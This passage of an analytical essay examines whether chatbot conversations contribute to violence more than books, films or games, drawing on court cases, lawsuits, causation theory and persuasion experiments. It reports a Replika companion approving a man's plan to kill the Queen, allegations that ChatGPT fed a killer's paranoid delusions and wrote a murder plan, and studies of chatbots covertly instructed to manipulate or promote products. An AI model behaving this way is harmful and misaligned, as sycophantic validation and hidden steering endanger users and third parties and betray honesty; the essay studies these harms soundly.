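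News coverage may be more dangerous than fiction here, as it seems to be with suicide. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) fitted a mathematical model to the dates of American attacks. They estimated that each mass killing with guns led to at least 0.3 further ones, with the added risk lasting about 13 days. They found no such pattern for shootings with fewer deaths, which get less national coverage. But they inferred imitation from the clustering of dates, which chance can also produce. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no more clustering than they would expect by chance. Some attackers clearly study earlier ones, since they say so in writings they leave behind, but it is much less certain that news coverage causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

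### Playing compared with watching

Unlike a film, a game responds to what the player does. To test whether that matters, a few researchers have had some people play a violent game and others watch it.

Polman and colleagues did this at two Dutch schools with 57 children aged 10 to 13, and included 56 of them in the analysis. The children, mostly in groups of three, drew lots to decide who did what. One played *Tekken*, a fighting game, for 15 minutes. Another watched the same game on a television, behind a partition. The third played *Crash Bandicoot*, which students had rated as roughly similar in action and frustration but not violent. At the end of the day, the children named classmates who had hit, teased, frightened or gossiped about someone during free play. The researchers counted only acts that the children thought were deliberately hostile.

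Boys who had played *Tekken* were more aggressive than boys who had watched it (*p* = 0.01), but the comparison was between eight boys and ten, and the *Tekken* players were not significantly more aggressive than boys who had played the harmless game. Among girls there was no difference. The result for boys could mean that violence affects players more than viewers, or that playing any game excites boys more than sitting still. Polman and colleagues acknowledge that a group that watched the harmless game would have helped to settle this. About a third of the children also knew what the study was for, and the ratings came from the children in the study.

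The effect seems to have been brief. Boys who had played or watched *Tekken* just before free play were more aggressive than boys who had done so earlier in the day, which fits arousal or priming better than a lasting change. Three earlier experiments had found no difference between playing and watching. Polman and colleagues reasonably attribute those results to poor matching between games and programmes. But one small positive result for boys doesn't outweigh three null ones by much, so their conclusion that violent games affect boys more than violent television does is too strong.

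In a larger experiment, reported in *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), Jih-Hsuan Lin randomly assigned 102 male college students to play a violent game, watch a recording of someone playing, or watch comparable scenes from a film. The players had larger increases in aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and physical arousal than either group of viewers. Lin did not measure whether the students acted aggressively toward anyone.

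Lin expected the difference to arise because players identify more with the character than viewers do, but found no sign of this. *Identification Matters*, Lin's second experiment, tested 169 male students and added a non-violent game for comparison. This time, when the game was violent, players did identify more with the character than viewers, and this went along with more aggressive feelings. The second experiment gives some support to the finding that playing has a stronger immediate effect on feelings, though it is by the same researcher. Neither experiment shows that players become more violent.

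These experiments test the effect of acting instead of watching, and a chatbot user does act, by typing, choosing a topic and sometimes playing a role. If acting out a fantasy makes people identify with it more, a long violent role-play with a chatbot might affect someone more than a novel with the same plot. But *Tekken* responds only to button presses, whereas a chatbot can respond to a user who says he hates his mother. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of replies tailored to what a person says. To test that in the same way, researchers would have to compare people who talk to a chatbot with people who read somebody else's conversation.

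### What chatbots said to people who planned or committed violence

No population study has measured whether chatbots raise or lower the rate of violence, so the evidence comes from individual cases, which need some caution. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, according to an OpenAI statement carried in FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, so some violent people will have used it even if it has no effect on violence, just as some school shooters will have played *Doom*. The content of the conversations is better evidence than the fact that they took place.

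The case of **Jaswant Singh Chail** is the best documented, because a court has examined it. On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, then 19, got into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded weapon and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the facts.

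Three weeks before his arrest, Chail joined Replika, an app that lets users create an artificial companion. He called his companion Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it answered, "I'm impressed", according to messages read out by prosecutors and quoted in VICE's *Man who tried to kill Queen with crossbow encouraged by AI chatbot*. He asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it assured him that this would be all right.

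But Chail had the plan before he had Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it early in 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the time of the offences, but that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". Chail applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the weapon in November, before he joined Replika. Sarai therefore cannot have been a but-for cause of the plan. It may have been a but-for cause of his carrying the plan as far as he did, and the psychiatrists' views on this were unusually close. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, thought he was psychotic and especially vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given him. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was not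 psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Chail also said that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

The same companion may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, Sarai replied that she wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Chail had an obvious motive to say he had changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted his account. News reports that mention only the chatbot's encouragement omit its apparent role in his surrender.

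A fixed work, *Star Wars*, also played a part in the case. Chail had loved the films all his life and came to see himself as a Sith Lord, one of their villains, named Darth Chailus. Hilliard gave weight to this identity as well as to Chail's belief in Sarai. The films gave him a role to imagine himself in, as they have given millions of others, but they could not respond when he asked whether to go ahead. Sarai reassured him about his own plan three days before he acted, which is good reason to think that she contributed more to the final step, though the films may well have contributed more to his Sith identity.

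**Stein-Erik Soelberg**, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025, according to police (Fortune, 2025). Almost all claims about ChatGPT's role are still allegations. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate. That suit alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that there were computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and finally convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

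Soelberg posted some of the conversations on social media, so parts of the record don't depend on lawyers. His estate asserts that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT, but its complaint also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", and people with paranoid illnesses sometimes attacked relatives long before chatbots existed. To assess the estate's claim, it would help to know what he believed about his mother before he started using ChatGPT, and whether he or the chatbot first suggested that she was part of the plot.

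**The Florida State University shooting** killed two people in April 2025. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. His trial will not begin before June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). After an initial review of the chat logs, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT for advice about weapons and about when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). His office later said that its criminal investigation into ChatGPT was continuing.

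One of the injured has also sued. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Mall (2026) alleges that Ikner talked with ChatGPT at length about suicide, mass shootings and notoriety, including how many victims an attack would need to get national attention, and that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. In its motion to dismiss her suit, the company added that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

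### Approval, delusion and information

Each case mainly concerns a different kind of influence. Sarai's messages expressed approval of a plan Chail already had. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions and gave Ikner information.

Approval can strengthen a person's resolve to commit violence. The effect is hard to measure because someone who asks for reassurance may go ahead whatever the answer is, though asking also suggests that he has doubts. A book can glorify assassins in general, but it can't tell a hesitant reader that his own plan is fine. Most people would hold a friend who said that partly responsible for what followed.

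Someone with a delusion that his mother is about to kill him may see an attack on her as self-defence, so a chatbot that feeds the delusion could contribute to a killing without ever mentioning violence. Books and films can feed delusions too, and people with psychosis sometimes find personal messages in broadcasts. Chail heard voices in radio static, but he had to supply the meaning himself, whereas a chatbot can add new details that fit the delusion and name real people. This seems to be the biggest difference between a conversation and a fixed work. A transcript could provide the best evidence here by showing which ideas came from the user and which from the system.

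Information can make an attacker more capable even when his mind is already made up. Fixed works can provide it too, and the best-known example is *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. OpenAI's point about public sources is a strong argument against causation. If Ikner could have found the same facts in a few minutes, the attack would probably have happened anyway, so Mall's claim that Ikner could not have acted without ChatGPT looks hard to prove. The point is a weaker defense against blame. A librarian does nothing wrong by telling a stranger when a building is busiest, unless the stranger has just spent an hour asking about mass shootings. If the logs contain what Mall alleges, the conversation around the answers matters more to blame than whether the facts were secret.

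Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT both fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

### The victim who chose nothing

When a user dies by suicide, the company can point to the user's own conduct, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. That argument doesn't work against Suzanne Adams, because she had no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT. She could not have heeded a warning or closed the app, and she did not receive whatever benefit he got in return for the risk.

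This doesn't make ChatGPT's causal contribution any larger. The same conversations may have contributed to both deaths, but they can support different legal complaints. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the suit by the estate of his mother, Adams, went ahead in state court. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death and whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide are not necessarily the same question, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other. The ruling was procedural and made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

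When someone attacks a third party, the attacker usually deserves most of the blame, though in these cases he may deserve less than usual. Hilliard took 14 months off Chail's sentence for the main offence because of Chail's mental disorder, but found his responsibility "still significant". That reduction does not automatically shift blame to Replika's makers, because illness can make an attacker less to blame without making anyone else more so.

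A chatbot's makers may have stronger reasons to act when other people are in danger. Reporting an adult to the police for his own protection overrides his privacy and his judgement about his own life, but a person planning to kill someone else has little claim to be left alone. OpenAI made a similar distinction in an August 2025 policy statement, quoted in Mall's complaint. It said that human reviewers may refer imminent threats to others to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. The statement was published after the Florida shooting, so it does not show what anyone checked that April. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada has since raised the same issue of when a company should warn the police.

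The difference also affects how we weigh good against harm. In the earlier invented example, chatbots saved 20 people from suicide and led to 10 other deaths, so one could at least say that users as a group were safer. If users had instead killed 10 relatives or strangers, the total would be the same, but the result would be much harder to justify to the victims' families, because the people who bore the risk were not the ones who benefited.

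## What answering a particular person adds to causal contribution

Plato complained that writing cannot answer anyone. In the *Phaedrus* (fourth century BC; trans. Harold Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1914), Socrates compares written words to painted figures that look alive. If you question written words, "they always say only one and the same thing". A text also reaches people who have no use for it as easily as people who understand it. Socrates prefers living speech because a speaker can tell whom to address and when to keep quiet.

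Socrates argues that the same speech can persuade one sort of person and fail to persuade another. A skilled speaker therefore studies the kinds of character and the kinds of speech, recognizes which kind of person he is addressing, and chooses his words and timing to suit. Socrates compares this to medicine, where a physician must know not only which drugs warm or cool the body but also which patients need them, when and how much. By this standard, using a chatbot is at least a little like visiting a doctor, because it can adapt its answers to the person, whereas a book is like a medicine that anyone can pick up.

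But Socrates expects a good speaker to understand both the listener and the truth about the subject. He contrasts this speaker with Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric who advised speakers to aim at what sounds probable and ignore what is true. Someone who can fit words to a listener but lacks knowledge or good will could do more damage than a bad book. The *Phaedrus* also doesn't explain how much of the result the speaker causes, which requires a theory of causation.

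### Influence, specificity and stability

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect anyway. In *Causation As Influence*, David Lewis (2000) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause, though she plainly broke the bottle.

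Lewis proposes imagining many small changes to a cause instead of simply removing it. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the shattering would have been different, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. For Lewis, one event influences another if a substantial range of changes to the first would have changed how, when or whether the second happened. Influence comes in rough degrees, which depend on how many such changes there are, how varied they are, and how much the effect varies with them.

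He also imagines a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance, and either order alone would have been enough. But soldiers obey the higher rank, so they advance because of the major. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, but if only the sergeant had shouted it, they would still have advanced.

A song and a chatbot can be competing causes in the same way. Suppose a woman keeps playing a song about quitting a job while a chatbot tells her to resign, and she resigns. If she would have followed the chatbot's advice whatever it was and whatever the song's lyrics were, the chatbot is in the major's position. If she had already decided to resign because of the song, the chatbot is in the sergeant's position.

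On this account, something can help cause a death even if the person would have died anyway. Lewis points out that the outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death. *Final Exit* apparently changed how some New Yorkers died but not how many, so it influenced those deaths in Lewis's sense. The account also weakens the defence that the same information was available elsewhere. If ChatGPT gave the man accused of the Florida State University shooting facts that he could have found elsewhere in minutes, and he used them, then the other sources were only backups, as Billy was. ChatGPT's answers would still be among the causes of what he did, even if he would have managed without them.

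Causal specificity, which is closely related to influence, is how finely changes in a cause determine which effect occurs. The philosopher James Woodward has made it part of his theory of causal explanation. A radio's switch determines whether there is any sound, and its tuning dial determines which of many stations you hear, so the dial is the more specific cause. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses the idea to separate causes that instruct from causes that merely permit. In a developing organism, the presence of one protein can set off the growth of a whole body part without determining its details.

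A news report of a celebrity's suicide may mostly affect whether a reader comes to harm, while the reader's own history determines the rest. A chatbot that wrote a user a personalized plan for murder, as one lawsuit alleges, would also affect what form the harm took. This specificity doesn't measure the size of the harm, though, since a cause that affects only whether harm happens can be just as necessary for it.

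Woodward also distinguishes causes by their stability, meaning whether a cause would still have its effect if the background conditions changed. A novel might push a reader towards despair only if he picks it up in a bad week, when his friends are away, and happens to take the hero's side. If any of these conditions changed, the effect might disappear. In a conversation, a speaker can try another approach when one fails, as Socrates says a physician can, so the effect may survive changes that would prevent a book from having its effect.

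### From listener to message and from message to act

When words affect what someone does, the listener's state can shape the message, and the message can influence the act. Responsiveness concerns only the first of these causal links. A fixed work such as a song lacks that link but can still strongly influence what someone does. For example, after news reports named a method of suicide, deaths by that method rose by 30%, although nobody had tailored the reports to individual readers.

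Chat logs are excellent evidence that a user's state affects the AI's replies, since they show the replies taking up what the user wrote. They are much poorer evidence that the replies affect what the user does, because despair can affect both the conversation and the user's actions. Someone who is getting worse writes darker messages, gets replies about darker subjects, and is more likely to die whatever the replies contain. The logs would therefore become darker before many deaths even if the replies had no effect.

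Even when both links are real, they may not join up. Lewis shows this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to do a certain thing. She reads his brain, finds that he is going to do it anyway, and leaves him alone. If she had found otherwise, she would have taken control and made him do it. The state of Jones's brain influences what she decides, and her decision, together with the state he is then in, influences what he does. But no change to his original state would have changed what he did in the end, because she would have corrected for it. (Lewis still counts that state as a cause of what Jones did, because a chain of influence connects them.)

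With chatbots, the gap is likely to be more ordinary. The replies might get slightly warmer or cooler with a user's mood, when only a much bigger difference, such as an urgent plea to wake his brother, would have changed what he did that night. In that case, adjusting the replies to his mood made no difference to what he did, even though a different reply could have.

The neuroscientist is also an extreme case of responsiveness, because she responds to Jones so that his own state will stop making a difference. A good crisis counsellor does something similar for a much kinder purpose, saying different things to different callers so that all of them get through the night. The outcome then depends less on the caller and more on the counsellor's aim, which makes the counsellor a stable cause of a good result. A sycophantic chatbot is also highly responsive, but it tends to have the opposite effect.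 It agrees with hopeful and hopeless users alike, which may widen the differences between them, so its effect depends heavily on who is using it.

### Measuring how well a reply fits the listener

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use information theory to turn specificity into a number. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause and its effect, which means how much you learn about the effect by knowing how someone has set the cause. For a cause *C* and an effect *E*, it is:

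I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains once you know the setting of the cause. The hat on the *C* means that someone sets the cause from outside instead of only observing it. This matters because sad people may choose sad songs, which would make mood and lyrics correlate even though no listener's mood changes the words of a song.

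Here the cause is the listener's state and the effect is the message. Suppose a listener is equally likely to be in crisis or not, and there is one message meant for each state. A fixed text is the same either way, so it carries 0 bits about the reader. Now take a chatbot whose reply matches the user's state 80% of the time. If you don't know the state, both replies are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If you do know it, the uncertainty that remains is:

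−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

The reply therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the user. A reply that always matched would carry 1 bit, and one chosen by coin toss would carry none.

A chatbot's specificity depends on who is using it as well as on the chatbot itself, so nobody can say how specific chatbots are in general without saying which users they mean. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined until someone assigns probabilities to the states of the cause. If only one user in 100 is in crisis, the same chatbot, still right 80% of the time, has a specificity of only about 0.01 bits.

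A high number of bits doesn't make a message more harmful. A chatbot that misjudged the user's state 80% of the time would carry 0.28 bits, the same as one that was right 80% of the time, because its errors would be just as informative. And a system that recognizes a crisis can use that information to help or to harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 500 are in crisis and the other 500 are in no danger whatever they read. Among those in crisis, 4% come to serious harm after an ordinary message, 2% after a hopeful one and 6% after a despairing one.

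| What the 1,000 people read | Information about each person | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary text, for everyone | 0 bits | 20 |
| The hopeful text, for everyone | 0 bits | 10 |
| The despairing text, for everyone | 0 bits | 30 |
| Replies matched 80% of the time: hopeful for a crisis, otherwise ordinary | 0.28 bits | 12 |
| Replies matched 80% of the time: despairing for a crisis, otherwise ordinary | 0.28 bits | 28 |

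The two chatbots carry the same information, but one harms 16 more people than the other. Fixed texts produce both the best and the worst results because they reach everyone in crisis, while the chatbots miss one person in five. Matching the message to the person is an advantage only when a message that suits one person is wrong for another, or when the right words depend on details no author could know. This is probably common in a real crisis, where it may matter, for example, that someone has a brother in the next room.

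Bits are also a poor measure of harm on the link from message to act. If half the people in crisis got the ordinary message and half got the despairing one, the despairing message would raise the rate of harm by half, from 4% to 6%. Yet knowing which message a person read would remove only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether that person came to harm, because most people in both groups would be unharmed.

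### Whether causation comes in degrees

Influence, specificity and stability all come in degrees, but philosophers disagree about whether causation itself does.

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, holds that several events usually cause an effect together. An event either is one of these causes or isn't, but the causes can contribute to different extents. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, compare this to a novel with two authors. It makes no sense to say that Terry Pratchett authored *Good Omens* "more" than Neil Gaiman did, but one of them may have contributed more of the ideas.

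Beebee and Kaiserman measure a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough by itself. Suppose a very drunk driver crashes in light rain. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82, and the rain contributed 0.18. If the storm was violent and the driver only slightly drunk, the storm contributed more than the drunkenness. They conclude that the same kind of act can contribute a lot in one situation and very little in another. The same must be true of a chatbot's reply, which could contribute a great deal to one user's death and almost nothing to another's.

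The shares also have to add up to one, so they depend on which circumstances count as causes rather than background. In a lawsuit, a company would want to list insomnia, a family quarrel and a bad year at school as causes, while the family would treat them as background.

Causes can be ranked by how close they come to being necessary for an effect, as well as how close they come to being sufficient. Carolina Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, imagines a bean dish with cilantro. The dish is mostly beans, but any kind would do, while no other herb could replace the much smaller amount of cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between these standards, and in *More of a Cause?* (2019) she argues that degrees of causation are an illusion.

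The same comparison could apply to a run of misfortunes and a single reply from a chatbot. Together, the misfortunes might come much closer to being enough to cause a person's death, though the person would still have died if any one of them had not happened. The reply might fall far short of being enough, yet the person would have lived without it.

Helen Beebee has since joined the critics in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes being more of a cause from causing more of something. Someone who adds ten litres of poison to a lake causes more of the pollution than someone who adds a drop, but nobody causes more of a single death than anyone else. The paper argues that if we rank the causes of a death, we must be ranking them by something else, such as how negligent each person was or how likely the death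 would have been without each of them, and that it is clearer to talk about that directly.

Their own paper is an example. Suppose one author had the main idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Saying which of them did more "causing" would add nothing to these facts. They also use the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that the separate rankings can't be combined into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a single complete one if it must respect unanimous verdicts, compare any two candidates without regard to a third, and not let any one ranking always decide the result.

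Sara Bernstein holds that one cause can contribute more to an outcome than another. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also defend degrees of causal contribution, and they have a formal measure. A cause scores lower the more other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each vote scores 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote scores 1 because no other voter would have to switch.

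*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that this measure closely predicts how people rate the members of a team. It also rejects the suggestion, which Baron and colleagues take seriously, that a middling rating just means people aren't sure. In an experiment about businesses dumping waste, some people were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause. Illari and colleagues don't think degrees of causation need a single correct measure to be useful. Scientists can agree that a poor diet causes disease even if they disagree about how to score diets.

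I would not trust people's rankings very far in these cases, though.

If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely, even though both were necessary. The same habit could make a chatbot look like a bigger cause of harm to a teenager than the teenager's unhappiness, simply because unhappiness is common among teenagers and an intimate conversation with a machine still strikes many adults as strange.

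Sartorio and Baron's group are right that there is no single correct ranking of the causes of a particular death. But one can still ask how likely the death was without the chatbot, how close the chatbot came to being enough to cause it, and how finely the chatbot's words shaped what happened. A chatbot might contribute more than a song by all of these measures or by only one. None of the answers would settle how much blame anyone deserves, and Illari and colleagues agree with the critics on this point.

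### More deaths or a larger share of them

Degrees of causation are less controversial for whole populations. Baron and colleagues find it plausible that, in Britain, smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. But even for populations, "stronger" can mean different things.

In an invented example, 113 of a book's readers die by suicide where researchers expected 100, and 20 of a chatbot's users die by suicide where they expected 10. The book has 13 excess deaths and the chatbot has 10, so the book did more harm in total. But the excess fraction, the share of deaths beyond the expected number, is 11.5% (13/113) for the book and 50% (10/20) for the chatbot.

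A health minister who could prevent only one of these harms would have reason to choose the book's. A father who wants to know whether his son would have lived without the chatbot needs the excess fraction, and the chatbot's 50% is far more troubling than the book's 11.5%. The added risk per person also matters. If readers and users began with the same risk, then the book had ten times as large an audience, and the chatbot raised each person's risk by nearly eight times as much as the book did.

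If the expected number is right, the chatbot was a but-for cause of at least ten of the 20 deaths and may have made no difference to the others, so the 50% does not mean that it was half the cause of each death.

These figures also would not show that responsiveness caused the difference, because the users might have spent 300 hours with the chatbot and the readers six hours with the book.

### Readers, printed words and mirrors

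Socrates may have been unfair to books. An editor of the *Phaedrus* suggests in an introduction that one of Plato's own dialogues may be able to engage a reader in something like a live exchange. Readers also choose what they read, as well as interpreting it. If people in crisis pick a despairing book 80% of the time and other people pick it 20% of the time, the choice of book provides 0.28 bits of information about whether the reader is in crisis, the same amount as the chatbot's reply.

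A reader can use a library to find text that suits him, but he has to do the matching himself. He has to know what he is looking for, and someone must already have written it. Once he has chosen a book, its text stays the same however he feels. A chatbot adapts its words to him with every reply, and it can write a sentence about his own brother that nobody has written before. Music services that choose the next song for a listener fall somewhere in between, because they adapt the sequence but not the songs themselves.

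It is harder to explain why identical words should do more harm in a chat window than in print. If two boys read the same sentence at the same low moment, one in a novel and the other in a chatbot's reply, the harm might well be the same. Responsiveness helps explain how the sentence reached the second boy, but it doesn't make the words themselves more harmful. He would have read the same thing if a program that strung words together at random had happened to produce that reply. But the random program would almost never produce it again, whereas a responsive system is likely to write something similar whenever someone in his state writes what he wrote. This repeatability matters for the risk to a population, even if it makes no difference to a single death.

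The same words can also mean different things in a conversation and in a book. The assurance Jaswant Singh Chail got from his Replika companion about his plan would have been about someone else's plan if it had appeared in a novel. A reply gets much of its meaning from the question it answers, so moving it into print can remove what made it dangerous.

A chatbot's reply depends on the system as well as the user if a different model, or the same model with different instructions, would have answered the same words differently. Lewis's account suggests this test, which can be applied to the description of technology by scholars in Techdirt as less a cause than a mirror. On that description, a chatbot may seem to return only what its user put in. But if OpenAI changed its instructions on self-harm as the Raines allege, the same message from Adam could have received a different answer before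 the change.

Repeating someone's thoughts can also have an effect of its own. A diary shows its owner only what he wrote, and he knows he wrote it. A chatbot that repeats the same despair in fluent, sympathetic prose can make it seem that someone else has considered the matter and agrees. But the mirror argument is right that the user's own brooding may be in Billy's position, ready to bring about the same act a little later. If he would have made the same decision alone with a diary, the chatbot may have influenced when or how he acted without making a difference to whether he did.

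## Whether conversation and personalization persuade more than fixed text

A chat log can't show what a user would have done without the chatbot. Experiments help by measuring the opinions of comparable people who didn't use one. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or read a fixed text, then compare how far each group's opinions move. Most of these experiments concern politics, charity or shopping, which are very different from suicide or violence, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether replying to a person persuades more than fixed text does.

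They also separate conversation from personalization, which real chatbots often combine. A chatbot with no prior information about its user can still respond to each message, and one with stored notes can also use them in its replies.

### Talking compared with reading

The largest comparison of conversation with fixed text is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, while some instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading its message, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points,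 or 52%.

Those figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so a short fixed text achieved roughly 70% of the conversations' effect. The other 30% may not come from responsiveness, because the conversations also gave the models several times as long to make their case. People can read 200 words in about a minute, and a pamphlet that took nine minutes to read might have closed some of the gap. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

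*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more strictly. It gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers and 14% of the game players. But the chatbot users were no more likely than the essay readers to say they now intended to act (29% in both groups). With about 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in intentions. The game also responded to whatever players typed, yet it raised the topic's importance for the fewest people, so interaction alone does not seem to be what persuades.

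*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, compared a chatbot with printed-style cards among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The chatbot had a covert goal of steering people towards one option, and the cards also gave one-sided arguments for an option. The chatbot was more persuasive than the cards about investments and, less strongly, about public policy. On health supplements, it did better only at reversing people's opinions, and only when explicitly instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view someone already leaned towards.

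Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it dull to talk to. They also note that the health cards, which participants took for reviews from focus groups, were unusually effective. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that we can't generalize the 41% from the political experiment to other subjects.

A chatbot's instructions can matter more than the chat format. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot displayed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly different from the search page. When the chatbot had instructions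 to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias.

The search page contained no sales talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good printed advertisement would have worked as well. It does suggest that moving content into a chat window changes little unless something steers the conversation. The seller's instructions do this in a shop, and the user's existing beliefs may do it in a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot.

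### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained others on conversations that included such details, and used another model to pick the replies most likely to persuade someone of the participant's age, politics and education. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), much less than the roughly three points that conversation added. No method of personalization added more than one point.

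A well-known earlier experiment seems to contradict this. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic facts about the person they were debating, which Gizmodo lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human who had no such facts. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812), leaving out ties. Gizmodo reported this as "64.4% more persuasive", which is a much stronger claim.

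Without the personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, equivalent to being more persuasive about 55% of the time, but that result is compatible with no difference. Testing whether the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, and the original paper got that comparison wrong. *Author Correction*, published by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in September 2026, reported that the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds with the data, with an interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase.

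The two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. The debate experiment was so small that its results were consistent with either a large benefit from personalization or none, while the political experiment was large enough to detect even a tiny benefit. They also used different kinds of data and different measures of agreement.

Some of the confusion also comes from the word "personalization," which can mean using data about someone collected in advance or adapting to what he says in conversation. In the political experiment, the models without personal data still responded to everything the participant wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added effect of having the data, not the full effect of adapting to him. If a user tells a chatbot about his brother in the first five minutes, a stored note about the brother adds little to that conversation, though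 it could matter when he comes back the next day.

Personalizing fixed text also has mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of written charity appeals. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both, appeals tailored to a different sort of person than the reader did worse than generic ones, so personalization can make a text less persuasive when the system misjudges its reader.

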